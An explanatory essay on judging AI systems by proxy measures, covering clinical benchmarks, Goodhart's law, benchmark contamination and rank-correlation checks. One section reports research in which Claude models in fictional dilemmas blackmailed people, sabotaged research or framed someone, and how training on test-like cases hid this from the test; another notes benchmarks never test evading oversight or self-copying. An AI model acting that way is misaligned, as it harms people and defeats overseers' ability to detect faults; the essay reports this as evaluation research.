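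The car would get credit for that manoeuvre under roadmanship, which doesn't depend on whether an action is legal. This makes roadmanship a more valid concept than a count of violations, but evaluators still have to choose how to measure it. If they use the time left before a possible collision, a developer could improve the score by making the car leave very large gaps, which might provoke drivers behind it to overtake dangerously.

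The choice of test site involves similar trade-offs. Testing on public roads gives the most realistic results, but no one can repeat the same traffic, and the test puts bystanders at risk. A fixed set of scenarios on a closed track is repeatable and allows a fair comparison between companies, but the companies can design their cars to pass it.

A clinic network faces these trade-offs when choosing among its own intermediate measures. An exam is easy to run and repeat, but a developer can train a model on similar questions. The share of alerts that clinicians accept is closer to the outcome, but if managers reward acceptance, clinicians can click "accept" without changing the treatment. Checking prescriptions would be harder to game but take more work. Using two measures with different weaknesses is often safer than searching for one that passes all four tests.

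### Ruling out and ruling in

Fraade-Blanar and colleagues write that a successful demonstration shows, at best, that a vehicle is "not unsafe". Passing a test of one ability proves little because other links in the chain can still fail. If the model knows the right drug for 95% of patients, the chain could still hold for almost none of them. But if it knows the right drug for only 30%, the chain can't hold for more than 30%, however good the other links are. Lacking a necessary ability is therefore strong evidence against deployment, while having it is weak evidence in favour.

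How strong the evidence from a pass or a fail is depends on how many unhelpful assistants also pass. Suppose 30% of assistants would help patients, and 95% of those and 60% of the rest pass a test of drug knowledge. Out of 1,000 assistants, 285 helpful and 420 unhelpful ones would pass, so passing raises the chance that an assistant is helpful from 30% to about 40%. Only 15 helpful ones would fail, along with 280 unhelpful ones, so failing lowers that chance to about 5%.

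As models improve, a test like this eventually can't even rule out unhelpful assistants. Once 95% of them pass too, the chance that an assistant is helpful is 30% whether it passes or fails. The network then needs a harder test or, more usefully, a test of another link.

A low score justifies ruling out a system only if the ability is necessary and the test measures it properly. A hospital might reject an assistant for failing questions about rare diseases when all it needs is a tool that notices missing vital signs. When the outcome is harmful, a low score is reassuring, because a model that truly lacks an ability essential to an attack can't supply it to an attacker. A high score is then a reason to investigate further.

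### Whether a benchmark can ever justify deployment

Zhang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) take this asymmetry further in their paper for the machine learning conference ICML, *Position: Benchmarks Cannot Establish Deployment Readiness of Clinical AI*. They argue that developers should use benchmarks to pick promising models but never to justify putting one into use. Their evidence is that many top-scoring models have failed at seemingly related clinical tasks, while others with modest scores have helped patients. They want more prospective studies, which follow what happens from the moment a tool goes into use, and policies that reward companies for running them.

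The systems with modest scores also count against using benchmarks to pick candidates. If a low-scoring system can help patients, the benchmark tested something the job didn't require, and a hospital that used it as a filter would have rejected a useful tool.

Developers of clinical benchmarks set similar limits on how their scores should be used. *CardioBench* (2026), a test on heart cases, "does not support autonomous deployment of any evaluated model". *RESPClinBench* (2026), which covers lung disease, recommends starting instead with simulations or "silent" trials, in which the software runs on real cases but no one sees its advice.

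*Position* has two versions of its abstract. One says benchmarks "fundamentally cannot" establish readiness, and the other says they "often tell us very little" about it. The milder claim summarizes the evidence so far and leaves open that a particular benchmark could do better. The stronger claim rules this out in principle, and the best counterargument to it comes from medicine.

Regulators sometimes approve drugs on a validated surrogate endpoint, such as blood pressure. A benchmark score could gain the same status if researchers showed, across enough deployments, that assistants with higher scores produced better outcomes. *Position: Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* (Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers can test medical benchmarks against evidence in this way, though it focuses on whether the tests reflect real clinical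 tasks. Regulators should require evidence that a benchmark predicts outcomes, as they did for blood pressure, rather than accept it because it sounds medically relevant.

A second reply is that a claim of "readiness" can be modest or ambitious, and even an imperfect test can support a modest one, as Salaudeen and colleagues point out. For example, a writing test is better evidence that a system can draft follow-up instructions for a doctor to read and correct than an exam is that it can change a patient's inhaler.

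Requiring a prospective study every time would also be a practical burden. *The Sisyphean Cycle of Hype and Fear in Medical AI* (Rudzicz, 2026) cites another study's count of 4,609 papers on language models in clinical medicine published between January 2022 and September 2025, of which 19 were prospective randomized trials. A strict rule might lead to more trials, or hospitals might ignore it. But the shortage of trials doesn't make benchmark scores more informative, and Penda's 12-week trial suggests that some of the missing studies would have been feasible.

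For a first deployment that could harm patients, Zhang and colleagues have the stronger argument, because a benchmark without evidence linking it to outcomes is like an unvalidated surrogate endpoint. The reply is stronger when a clinic wants to replace the model inside an assistant that has already done well in a trial. The notes, alerts and clinicians stay the same, so a benchmark can test most of what has changed. Even then, the clinic should check a sample of alerts, because a new model might score higher on the benchmark but write longer warnings that clinicians don't finish reading.

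## Recognising indicators chosen because they are easy to measure

Working backwards from the outcome takes effort, so evaluators often start from whatever they can already measure. A clinic network choosing an AI assistant will probably see the model's exam score first, because the developer has published it. The score may be useful, but being available doesn't make it a good predictor of patient outcomes.

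### Why convenient measures win

A benchmark comes with questions and answers already written, and a computer can mark the results in hours. Rival developers have usually run the same benchmark, so a developer can also see how its system ranks. Having a physician review notes in a Nairobi clinic offers none of these advantages. Researchers also reuse data heavily. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding that more than 70% of the benchmark datasets in prominent computer vision papers came from other fields. Collecting new data also earns researchers less prestige than building models.

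A good score also helps to sell the product. Eriksson and colleagues mention an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to do well on ARC-AGI, a benchmark of abstract puzzles, so lack of money can't always explain why developers skip field trials. A trial also takes longer, might produce an embarrassing result, and doesn't earn the developer a place on a leaderboard.

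Eriksson and colleagues reviewed about 110 studies, all chosen because they criticised benchmarks. Their review is therefore a good guide to what can go wrong, but it can't show how often problems occur.

### How often designers take the easy route

For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) searched 46,114 papers from six leading AI conferences and found 2,189 that mentioned both benchmarks and language models. A language model narrowed these to 522. Then 29 experts read those 522 and kept the 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark.

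About 39% of these benchmarks took at least some questions from whatever dataset was readily available, and 12% used no other source. In 81%, at least part of the score depended on whether an answer exactly matched a key. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. Of the papers, 78% defined what they were measuring, though experts would dispute nearly half of those definitions. Only 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models, so in most of the others a reader can't tell whether a small lead is due to chance.

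Questions borrowed from an existing exam can mislead in ways that are easy to miss. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics exam that students sit without calculators. The examiners chose numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, so a model's score wouldn't predict its performance on large numbers, which are harder for language models. Bean and colleagues' percentages are approximate, because pairs of reviewers who read the same paper agreed only moderately.

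Medical licensing exams are a convenient source of test questions for language models. Alaa and colleagues looked at the 100 most cited papers on medical language models from the previous five years and found that 60% tested models on public benchmarks made from exams, while the other 40% used hospital data. Exams make sense for people because examiners have refined them over decades of observing human candidates. But a medical student who passes has usually also learned to examine patients and talk to them, whereas a model may have learned only to answer exam questions. Alaa and colleagues found significant gaps when they compared exam benchmarks with hospital records.

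*Beyond the Leaderboard* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) checked 56 medical benchmarks against 46 criteria. It found a widespread disconnect from clinical practice, little protection against models having seen the questions in training, and few tests of whether a model recognises its own uncertainty. The criteria in the 2025 version include whether medical experts helped design the benchmark and whether it follows international coding standards. Both are sensible, but they are also easy to check from a paper, and a benchmark could meet them without predicting anything about patients.

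### What the easy tests leave out

Rajkomar, Sudarshan and colleagues (2026), in *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation*, examined the questions in six public benchmarks. A language model sorted 18,707 consumer health queries by topic, type of patient and purpose. Two physicians checked a sample of 80 and found 97% of the labels reasonable.

Managing a chronic disease accounted for 5.5% of the queries in the six benchmarks but 39% of visits to doctors' offices in the United States, and preventive care accounted for 2.7% of queries but 23% of visits. Data from wearables such as fitness trackers appeared in 17.7% of queries, while text copied from a medical record appeared in only 0.6%. A clinic in Kenya or Nigeria would find only 39 queries that mention malaria. Suicidal thoughts came up in 73 queries, but 62 of those were posts from an online forum and only 9 came from the newer benchmarks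 built around conversations and wearable data. A chatbot could therefore score well on all six benchmarks and still respond badly to a suicidal user.

Visits to American doctors are an imperfect comparison, because people ask a chatbot things they would never book an appointment for. The share of queries from older adults (4.6%) may also be an underestimate, since the method counted only queries that mentioned or implied the person's age. Rajkomar and colleagues didn't test whether models do worse on the neglected topics; they argue that the benchmarks provide almost no evidence either way.

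The gap is wider for dangerous capabilities. The code of practice for the EU's AI Act lists abilities and tendencies that developers of the most powerful models should assess. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to match 194,955 questions from six well-known benchmarks to that list. On average, 61.6% of the relevant questions tested whether a model tends to state false information as fact, and 31.2% tested whether it performs reliably. None tested whether a model could evade human oversight, copy itself or carry out AI research on its own.

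The choice of benchmarks explains part of that zero. Prandi and colleagues started with tests that five large developers report and left out those for coding. The remaining six consist of questions with short answers, which can't show whether a model is able to copy itself to another computer. Developers may test for such abilities in other ways, but a regulator who accepted only the most popular benchmarks would learn nothing about some of the risks that worry people most.

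A benchmark can also measure something other than what its name suggests. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. They reasoned that two tests of the same thing should rank models in a similar order. Safety benchmarks with the same stated subject often ranked the models differently. In some cases, rankings were more similar between tests that shared a format, such as multiple choice, than between tests that shared a subject.

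One of the tests was BBQ, a set of questions about social stereotypes that is often the only bias benchmark companies report for a new model. Models' rankings on BBQ accuracy were closer to their rankings on a reasoning test than to their rankings on other bias tests. A company could therefore announce progress on bias when its model had only become better at reasoning. Disagreement between bias tests doesn't by itself prove that one is bad, because each might measure a different form of bias. Desai and colleagues also left out benchmarks that need human markers or a conversation with the model, so they couldn't check whether these less convenient tests do any better.

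### How a good measure goes bad

A measure that predicts an outcome well can stop predicting it once people use the measure to make decisions. This is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical patterns tend to break down once people use them for control. The breakdown has several causes, which need different remedies.

A high score can mislead because it is partly luck. Suppose a clinic network tests 20 assistants and buys the one with the highest score. Each score is the assistant's ability plus chance error, and each of these has a standard deviation of about 3 points. The winner will score about 8 points above average, but on average only 4 of those points will be ability. If the network tests 100 assistants, the winner will score about 10.6 points above average, of which 5.3 will be ability. Testing more assistants therefore finds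 a better one, but its score overstates its ability by more. *Embedded Agency* (2019) treats this as the easiest form of Goodhart's law to overcome, because a buyer who knows how noisy the scores are can discount them. Retesting the winner on new questions also works.

A very high score can indicate a worse result than a moderately high one. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) models a measure as the true goal plus an error. If the errors follow a normal distribution, a higher score still tends to mean a better result. But if very large errors are common enough, compared with very large differences in the goal itself, then among the top scores a higher score tends to mean a worse result. For example, if most assistants' scores are off by a few points but a handful of mediocre models have gained 40 points by memorising the answers, a buyer who insists on the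 highest score will get one of the mediocre models.

The relationship between an indicator and an outcome can also change outside the range where anyone has checked it. An assistant that flags more notes will catch more errors, up to a point, but one that flags every note doesn't help, because someone still has to check them all.

People can also game an indicator by changing what they do in order to improve the number. A developer can train a model on questions like those in the test, or submit the best of 50 versions. Even without gaming, raising an indicator may not improve the outcome, because the indicator may never have caused it. Careful clinicians may write fuller notes and have healthier patients, but software that makes notes longer won't make patients healthier.

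### The retirement of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified shows that even a carefully built benchmark can become less useful over time. It gives a model a bug report from a real open-source software project and runs hidden tests on the model's fix. To create it in 2024, OpenAI had three software engineers review each of 1,699 problems and kept 500. AI developers soon began reporting scores on it whenever they released a model.

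In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* announced that the company had stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores. Engineers had examined 138 problems that an earlier model, o3, didn't reliably solve, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In one problem, the hidden tests required a function name that the problem description never mentioned, so a correct fix that used another name would fail.

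Some of the answers were also in the models' training data. The original bug fixes are public, and all the leading models that OpenAI checked could reproduce a fix or details of the problem description for at least some tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered nearly impossible. While working on one of them, it recalled release notes that revealed a requirement missing from the description.

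The flaws affect about 82 of the 500 problems, so a model that solved all the others would score about 84%. To score higher, it would have to pass tests that reject many correct answers, which is much easier if it has memorised the original fix. The best score at the time was 80.9%. The benchmark could still distinguish weak models from strong ones, but it had become a poor way to choose between the best.

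OpenAI chose problems that a model had failed, so the flaw rate doesn't apply to the other 362. It also didn't measure how many points memorisation had added to each model's score. But outside evaluators have reached a similar conclusion, and the research group Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, where it found fewer and milder signs of memorisation. Part of that benchmark is also public, so models may eventually memorise it too.

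### Training on cases like the test

A test can lose its value even if nobody leaks the answers. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) describes Anthropic's attempts to stop its Claude models from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas. In these tests, a model could pursue its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did something like this 22% of the time.

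The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the AI behaved well, which reduced the rate of misbehaviour to 15%. Examples in which the AI also explained its values reduced it to 3%, and a larger set of those reduced it to about 1%. But training on dilemmas like those in the test didn't reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits of other situations. Anyone who looked only at the test would have wrongly concluded that the problem was nearly solved.

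The researchers got better results by training the model on conversations in which a person faced the dilemma and the AI gave advice. This matched the best result on the original test with about 1/28 of the data, and the model also did better on the audits.

Kutasov and colleagues warn that training on the test scenarios makes misbehaviour harder to detect. A rate of 1% would have been good news from a model that had never seen such dilemmas, but from one trained on thousands of them it is weak evidence about how the model behaves elsewhere. The researchers still consider direct training sensible for a narrow fault, such as one known trick for getting around a model's safeguards. The audits are a more independent indicator, but they are also automated tests run by the same company, not a record of real use.

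### Injury rates at Texas City

The explosion at BP's Texas City refinery on 23 March 2005 killed 15 people and injured 180. BP had been judging safety partly by its injury rate, which is convenient because managers can compare it between sites, but is a poor guide to the risk of explosions.

BP's efforts had made its workers safer from everyday accidents but had done little to reduce the danger of major ones. An independent panel concluded that the company "mistakenly interpreted improving personal injury rates" as a sign that its refineries were controlling the risk of major accidents, according to CBS News. The US Department of Energy (2007) wrote in a safety advisory that the injury data had created a false sense of confidence.

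The regulator also relied on injury rates. American workplace inspectors concentrated on sites where these were high, an investigator explained in Oil & Gas Journal's *CSB's final report cites 'broken safety culture' at BP*. They had carried out only one planned inspection of how the refinery managed the risk of major accidents, in 1998, despite its history of fatal accidents. When a company and its regulator use the same convenient indicator, neither is likely to notice the risks it leaves out.

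Better warnings were available, though none was as easy to plot on a chart as an injury rate. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) lists a 2002 study that warned of a major incident, a 2003 audit that found the site's equipment in poor condition, and a 2005 statement of key risks that included "Texas City kills someone".

### Checks for a convenient indicator

Someone who receives an evaluation can ask a few questions to find out whether convenience drove the choice of measure:

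- Did anyone name the outcome before choosing the measure? If a report starts with a benchmark and mentions patients only in the conclusion, probably not.
- What score would have stopped deployment? If nobody can give a number, the test probably had no influence on the decision.
- How well does a useless system do? Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, cites a study in which software that did nothing passed 38% of the airline booking tasks in a benchmark.
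- Do the test cases resemble the real ones? A clinic network can sort a few hundred of its own visits by age, illness and urgency and compare them with the benchmark.
- Has the developer trained the model on the test or on similar cases? If so, the evaluator needs a result from a different kind of test.
- Which results did the developer leave out? Publishing the best three of ten scores is another way to select on luck.

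Penda's audit of 100 cases does fairly well here. The cases came from its own clinics, and a finding of unsafe advice would have been an obvious reason to hold back deployment. But Penda's own staff did the grading.

### When the cheap measure predicts better

An indicator that fails one of these checks may still be worth using, and it is a mistake to reject one just because it is cheap or slightly off target. A measure that matches the outcome closely may be so noisy in a small study that it predicts worse than a less faithful one. Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023), in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, express this trade-off in a formula:

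quality = r / √(1 + noise/signal)

Here r is the correlation, across many past experiments, between the true effect on the indicator and the true effect on the outcome. Noise is the variance of the chance error in the new experiment's estimate of the effect on the indicator. Signal is how much the true effect on the indicator varies between experiments. The result is the correlation between the estimated effect on the indicator and the true effect on the outcome.

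Suppose the clinic network can either have physicians re-examine a few patients or count errors in everybody's notes. The figures below are invented.

| Indicator | r | Noise/signal in a small pilot | Quality in a small pilot | Quality with ten times as many patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians re-examine patients | 0.9 | 8 | 0.30 | 0.67 |
| Errors in the notes | 0.6 | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.59 |

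In the small pilot, counting errors is the better guide, even though it matches the outcome less closely. Noise shrinks in proportion to the number of patients, so re-examination becomes the better guide once the pilot is about six times as large.

Tripuraneni and colleagues compared short-term metrics across 307 experiments with a large recommendation system. One metric usually agreed with the long-term outcome when both gave a clear result, but it gave a clear result in only 6% of experiments. Another agreed less often but gave a clear result in 37%, and its quality score was higher, at 0.26 compared with 0.17. A third, which the researchers had intuitively thought reasonable, scored only 0.03. A weighted combination of the three scored highest, at 0.30.

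Even 0.30 is low for a high-stakes decision. If the effects follow a normal distribution centred on zero, the chance that the indicator points in the right direction is 1/2 + arcsin(quality)/π, or about 60%. That is useful to a company that runs hundreds of experiments, because its slightly more numerous successes outweigh its many small mistakes. But a hospital deciding once whether to let software advise on prescriptions has no other successes to offset a mistake.

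An evaluator who can observe both the indicator and the outcome can combine them. *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star* (Chou, 2026) describes a method used at Netflix, where the indicator might be how much subscribers watch and the outcome whether they stay. The method takes a weighted average of the effects on the two measures and gives the outcome more weight as the experiment grows. In Chou's simulations, the true effects on the two measures have a correlation of 0.8. With those settings, and both measures on the same scale, the formula gives the outcome about 1% of the weight with 1,000 users in each group, 44% with 20,000 and 80% with 100,000. A clinic network could combine errors in the notes with treatment failures in the same way.

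To do so, it would need past experiments that measured both. Tripuraneni and colleagues had 307 such experiments, each with roughly a million users or more, while a clinic network might find two or three comparable trials. The method also assumes that the new experiment resembles the old ones. That assumption fails if a developer has since trained its model to do well on the indicator, because r may have fallen without anyone noticing.

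Measuring an indicator more precisely won't make it useful if it has almost nothing to do with the outcome. If r is zero, quality is zero however much data the evaluator collects, so even a perfectly accurate injury rate would not have helped BP foresee the explosion.

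## Checking whether scores rank systems as real use does

The easiest way to test an indicator is to rank a group of AI systems by their scores on it, rank them again by a measure closer to the outcome, and check how well the two rankings agree. If the assistants with the best exam scores also give the best advice in clinics, the exam can help a clinic network choose between them. The evaluator may not need to run a new study, because others have often published both sets of scores.

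The usual measure of agreement is Spearman's rank correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of systems and d is the difference between a system's two ranks. The result runs from −1 (opposite orders) to 1 (identical orders). Because the formula uses only ranks, evaluators can compare scores on different scales, such as the percentage of correct answers and a doctor's rating out of five.

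### Exam scores and clinical tasks

Kim and Yoon (2025), in *Questioning Our Questions*, compared medical language models' benchmark scores with their performance on clinical tasks. They searched for studies that had tested at least three models on a clinical task, and narrowed 19,322 papers to 168. These contained 702 evaluations of 85 models on 195 tasks. They then looked up the models' scores on nine medical and six general benchmarks, and calculated how closely each benchmark's ranking of the models matched their ranking on each task.

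The best predictor was MedQA, a set of questions from American medical licensing exams, with a rank correlation of 0.59. The medical benchmarks correlated with one another at 0.79 on average, so a medical benchmark score is a better guide to other benchmark scores than to performance on clinical tasks. MedQA's correlation also varied a lot with the type of task:

| What the models had to do | Rank correlation with MedQA | Number of tasks |
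|---|---|---|
| Recommend treatment | 0.80 | 5 |
| Show clinical knowledge | 0.70 | 25 |
| Diagnose | 0.70 | 26 |
| Answer patients' questions | 0.52 | 7 |
| Manage a patient's care overall | 0.48 | 14 |
| Extract information from clinical text | 0.28 | 13 |

This is discouraging for a clinic network that wants an assistant like Penda's, which has to find the relevant facts in a clinician's notes before it can give advice. Among medical specialties, MedQA's correlation was lowest in general internal medicine, the specialty closest to a primary care clinic's work, at 0.38 across 22 tasks.

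### What counted as clinical performance

Kim and Yoon describe their measure as real-world clinical performance, but none of its 702 evaluations measured what happened to patients. Multiple-choice questions were used in 66% of them, and people rated the models' answers in the other 34%. The material came from written case descriptions in 39% of the evaluations, quizzes in 23% and specialist board exams in 16%.

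MedQA scores had a correlation of 0.76 with board exams, 0.66 with quizzes, 0.58 with questions that patients often ask and 0.54 with written cases. The board exam figure is close to the 0.79 correlation between medical benchmarks, which makes sense because both compare one exam with another. Exams and quizzes made up so much of the data that the overall correlation of 0.59 probably overstates how well MedQA would predict performance in a clinic. Question format doesn't explain much of the difference, since the correlation was 0.60 for multiple-choice evaluations and 0.55 for human ratings.

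About 42% of the medical benchmark scores were missing, and Kim and Yoon estimated them from the models' other scores. This makes the medical benchmarks look more alike than they may be, so MedQA's small lead over the next few (0.54 to 0.56) doesn't mean much.

### A test against hospital records

Alaa and colleagues got closer to real care by using patient records from a large academic medical center. They matched each MedQA question to 10 patients whose doctors had written the same drug or diagnosis in their notes. A model that knew from the exam question which drug to give should also have been able to choose it for those patients. The table shows the accuracy of seven models on both, with ranks worked out from their figures:

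| Model | MedQA accuracy | Accuracy on hospital notes | MedQA rank | Hospital rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PMY MedLlama | 75% | 36% | 1 | 4.5 |
| GPT-4 | 71% | 28% | 2 | 6 |
| JSL MedLlama | 61% | 37% | 3 | 3 |
| Chimera Llama | 60% | 45% | 4 | 2 |
| Biomerge | 57% | 36% | 5 | 4.5 |
| Llama 3 | 54% | 48% | 6 | 1 |
| Orpomed | 49% | 24% | 7 | 7 |

The squared differences in rank add up to 57.5, so

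ρ = 1 − 6 × 57.5 / (7 × 48) ≈ −0.03

These figures show essentially no correlation, although Alaa and colleagues call it a "modest correlation". GPT-4 often failed to give an answer on the hospital notes, which might have distorted the result, but leaving GPT-4 out raises the correlation only to about 0.1.

When a model had answered a MedQA question correctly, its accuracy on the matching patients was between 1 and 14 percentage points higher than its accuracy on all patients. Llama 3, for example, scored 56% on the matching patients and 48% on all patients. A correct exam answer is therefore only weak evidence that the model can handle similar patients.

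Several things could explain the poor match. MedQA gives the model a list of possible answers, and all the models did worse when the list was longer. Hospital notes have no such list and contain many details irrelevant to the decision. The comparison with hospital notes is also flawed because it treats whatever the doctor wrote as correct, and two patients who received the same drug may have had little else in common. With only seven models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.8 to 0.7. The poor match is a reason to doubt MedQA, but it doesn't refute Kim and Yoon's higher figure.

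The method may be more useful than this first result. Alaa and colleagues suggest that hospitals run such checks on their own records and publish only how well each benchmark did, so that no patient data leaves the hospital. A clinic network could do the same with a few thousand old notes and repeat it whenever a new model came out.

### Whether a medical test adds anything

In Kim and Yoon's data, two of the general benchmarks correlated with clinical performance almost as strongly as MedQA did. The correlation was 0.54 for GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and 0.52 for HumanEval, a programming test. This is probably because stronger models do better at nearly everything, so any reasonable test will rank them in roughly the right order.

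This is why incremental validity matters. Suppose a clinic network already has general scores for six assistants and wonders whether to pay for a medical test as well. The figures are invented:

| Assistant | General score | Medical score | Sound care plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 55 | 50% |
| B | 60 | 65 | 50% |
| C | 75 | 70 | 65% |
| D | 75 | 80 | 65% |
| E | 90 | 85 | 80% |
| F | 90 | 95 | 80% |

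The medical score has a rank correlation of 0.96 with sound care plans, but it adds no information about the plans once the network knows the general score. A and B have the same general score, and B scores 10 points higher on the medical test, yet B's plans are no better. The same is true of D and C, and of F and E.

With real data, an evaluator can combine two tests and see how much the prediction improves. If r₁ and r₂ are the tests' correlations with the outcome and r₁₂ is their correlation with each other, the best weighted combination has a correlation R with the outcome, where

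R² = (r₁² + r₂² − 2r₁r₂r₁₂) / (1 − r₁₂²)

MedQA's correlation averages 0.87 with general benchmarks and 0.81 with other medical ones. If its correlation with GSM8K, a school maths test, is also 0.87, using both tests would give a correlation with clinical performance of 0.59, compared with 0.54 for GSM8K alone and 0.59 for MedQA alone. If the correlation between the two tests is 0.75, the combination would reach 0.61. So adding MedQA to GSM8K helps a little, but there is almost no gain from adding GSM8K to MedQA. These estimates are rough because the formula used here is meant for ordinary correlations, and the inputs are rank correlations averaged over many small studies.

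General tests also predict some kinds of medical safety. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark from questions that doctors had sent to specialists, and had experts rate how much harm each possible action or omission could do. Safety scores had a correlation of 0.61 with a test of advanced science questions and 0.64 with a public vote on which chatbot gives better answers, according to PPC Land's *Stanford study finds AI medical models make severe clinical errors*. But no existing benchmark predicted completeness (whether a model recommended all the critical actions). This is a serious gap because omissions accounted for more than 80% of the severe errors in the study. A new medical test is most likely to add information if it measures abilities that general tests miss, such as completeness.

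### A contest with hidden tasks

Evaluators of AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps using software tools, have begun to check rankings too. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues, 2026) proposes ranking agents by predictive validity instead of average score. It defines predictive validity as the correlation between agents' ranks on a benchmark and their ranks on tasks outside it. This definition is narrower than the usual one, because the outside tasks can be just another test.

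They suggest three checks of increasing difficulty. The easiest holds back some of the benchmark's own tasks. They consider a pass uninformative and a failure damning. The next ranks agents on some kinds of equipment, such as chillers, and tests them on another, such as hydraulic pumps. The hardest rewords the tasks by renaming machines or adding irrelevant details, which shouldn't affect an agent that understands the job.

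*Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (Patel, Shyalika and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest for agents that help maintain industrial equipment. Teams could see their scores on 11 public tasks while they worked. The organisers then ran each team's best entry on 11 hidden tasks involving unfamiliar types of equipment. Public and hidden rankings had a correlation of 0.69 in the planning track, but −0.13 in the execution track, where teams changed how the agents carried out a fixed plan. That track's public leader fell from 73% on the public tasks to 45% on the hidden ones, while two other teams rose from 45% to 64%.

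Of the contest's 149 teams, only 20 had planning entries to compare and only 13 had execution entries. With so few entries, the true correlation for execution could be anywhere from −0.64 to 0.45, and *Beyond Static Leaderboards* treats the result as suggestive only. With 11 tasks, each worth about 9 points, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 15 points. Many of the changes in rank could therefore be due to chance, and noise in both scores pulls a correlation towards zero even when the underlying abilities carry over perfectly.

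The contest shows that an 11-task leaderboard is a bad way to pick a winner. It can't show whether benchmarks rank AI models correctly, because every team had to use the same model, Llama-3-70B, and could change only the instructions or code around it. It also can't show whether the scores predict performance in real use, because the hidden tasks were test tasks too. Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues acknowledge that they have no data linking their rankings to results such as fewer incidents or false alarms at a working plant.

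Rankings don't always change much when models are tested on hidden tasks. On the NOHARM benchmark, models' ranks on the published cases correlated at 0.92 with their ranks on the secret ones. NOHARM compared a much wider range of models on many more cases, but its secret cases came from the same source as the published ones. It passed the easiest of the three checks, which is useful evidence that the models hadn't memorised the answers but weak evidence of how they would affect patients.

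### Few systems, many of them related

How precise a correlation is depends on the number of systems, however many questions each one answers. Suppose an evaluator finds a correlation of 0.6. The range of true values that fit the data is roughly:

| Number of independent systems | Range for an observed correlation of 0.6 |
|---|---|
| 7 | −0.28 to 0.93 |
| 13 | 0.07 to 0.87 |
| 20 | 0.21 to 0.82 |
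| 50 | 0.39 to 0.75 |

Most evaluators will struggle to find 50 independent systems. Kim and Yoon had 85 models, but just over half of their evaluations were of models in the GPT family. Related models tend to share strengths and weaknesses, so they provide less information than the same number of unrelated models, just as patients of the same clinician provide less information in a trial.

The typical task in their data also compared fewer than four models. Three models can finish in only six possible orders, and half of those give a correlation of 0.5 or more by chance. Chance effects mostly average out over the 90 or so tasks behind the overall figure, so the 0.59 isn't due to chance. The 0.80 for treatment comes from five tasks, so it could be due to chance.

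### A narrow range at the top

A hospital usually chooses among a few leading models with similar scores. A correlation calculated across all models, including ones several years old, overstates how well scores predict which of those few will do best in real use. Statisticians call this restriction of range. Height helps a great deal in basketball, but it is a much weaker predictor of who is best among professional players, who are nearly all tall.

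If the scores of the systems under consideration spread only a fraction u as widely as those of all systems, a correlation of r shrinks to

r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

If the leading models' MedQA scores spread a quarter as widely as those of all models, the correlation of 0.59 would fall to about 0.18 among them. The model with the higher MedQA score would be better on the clinical task about 70% of the time for two models picked at random from the full range, but only about 56% of the time for two leading models. MedQA scores have almost certainly bunched together in this way, since OpenAI's o1-preview had already reached 96% in 2024.

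The NOHARM results show signs of this. In a 2026 version of the study, safety scores rose with general and medical benchmark scores across the full range of models, but the relationship broke down among the best models. The formula assumes that the relationship is the same at every level of ability, so the true correlation among the best models may be even lower.

A hospital can still use such a benchmark to rule out weak systems, but it shouldn't pay more for a model just because it scored 96% instead of 94%.

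### Rankings that reverse in new settings

A ranking can also be right in one setting and wrong in another. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) gives the example of software trained to recognise collapsed lungs on X-rays. The software learned to look for chest tubes, which appeared in many of the images because doctors insert them to treat the condition after diagnosing it.

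This can reverse a ranking. Suppose that 80% of the collapsed lungs in a hospital's archive appear with a tube. One model spots every case with a tube and half of the others, so it catches 90% of the cases in the archive. A second model catches 80% of cases whether or not there is a tube. The first model scores higher on the archive, but patients arriving in the emergency room don't have tubes yet, so there it catches only 50% while the second still catches 80%.

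Many researchers have considered such reversals rare, because models that are more accurate on familiar data are usually more accurate on new data too, a pattern they call "accuracy on the line". *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, the paper behind the Stanford article, argues that this pattern reflects the test data more than the models. A model that relies on a misleading clue will keep doing well if the clue is still present in the new data. Most of the leading datasets in the paper's audit showed the pattern, so they may be poor tests of whether models depend on such clues. The paper recommends looking for events that change the clues naturally, such as a pandemic.

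A positive correlation across a whole test set can also hide groups of cases where the trend reverses. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports groups of test images on which models with higher accuracy on familiar data did worse. Some of these groups made up more than half of the test set, even though accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on the full test set were positively correlated. The researchers used a method designed to find such groups, so the result shows that they exist but not how often a hospital would encounter one.

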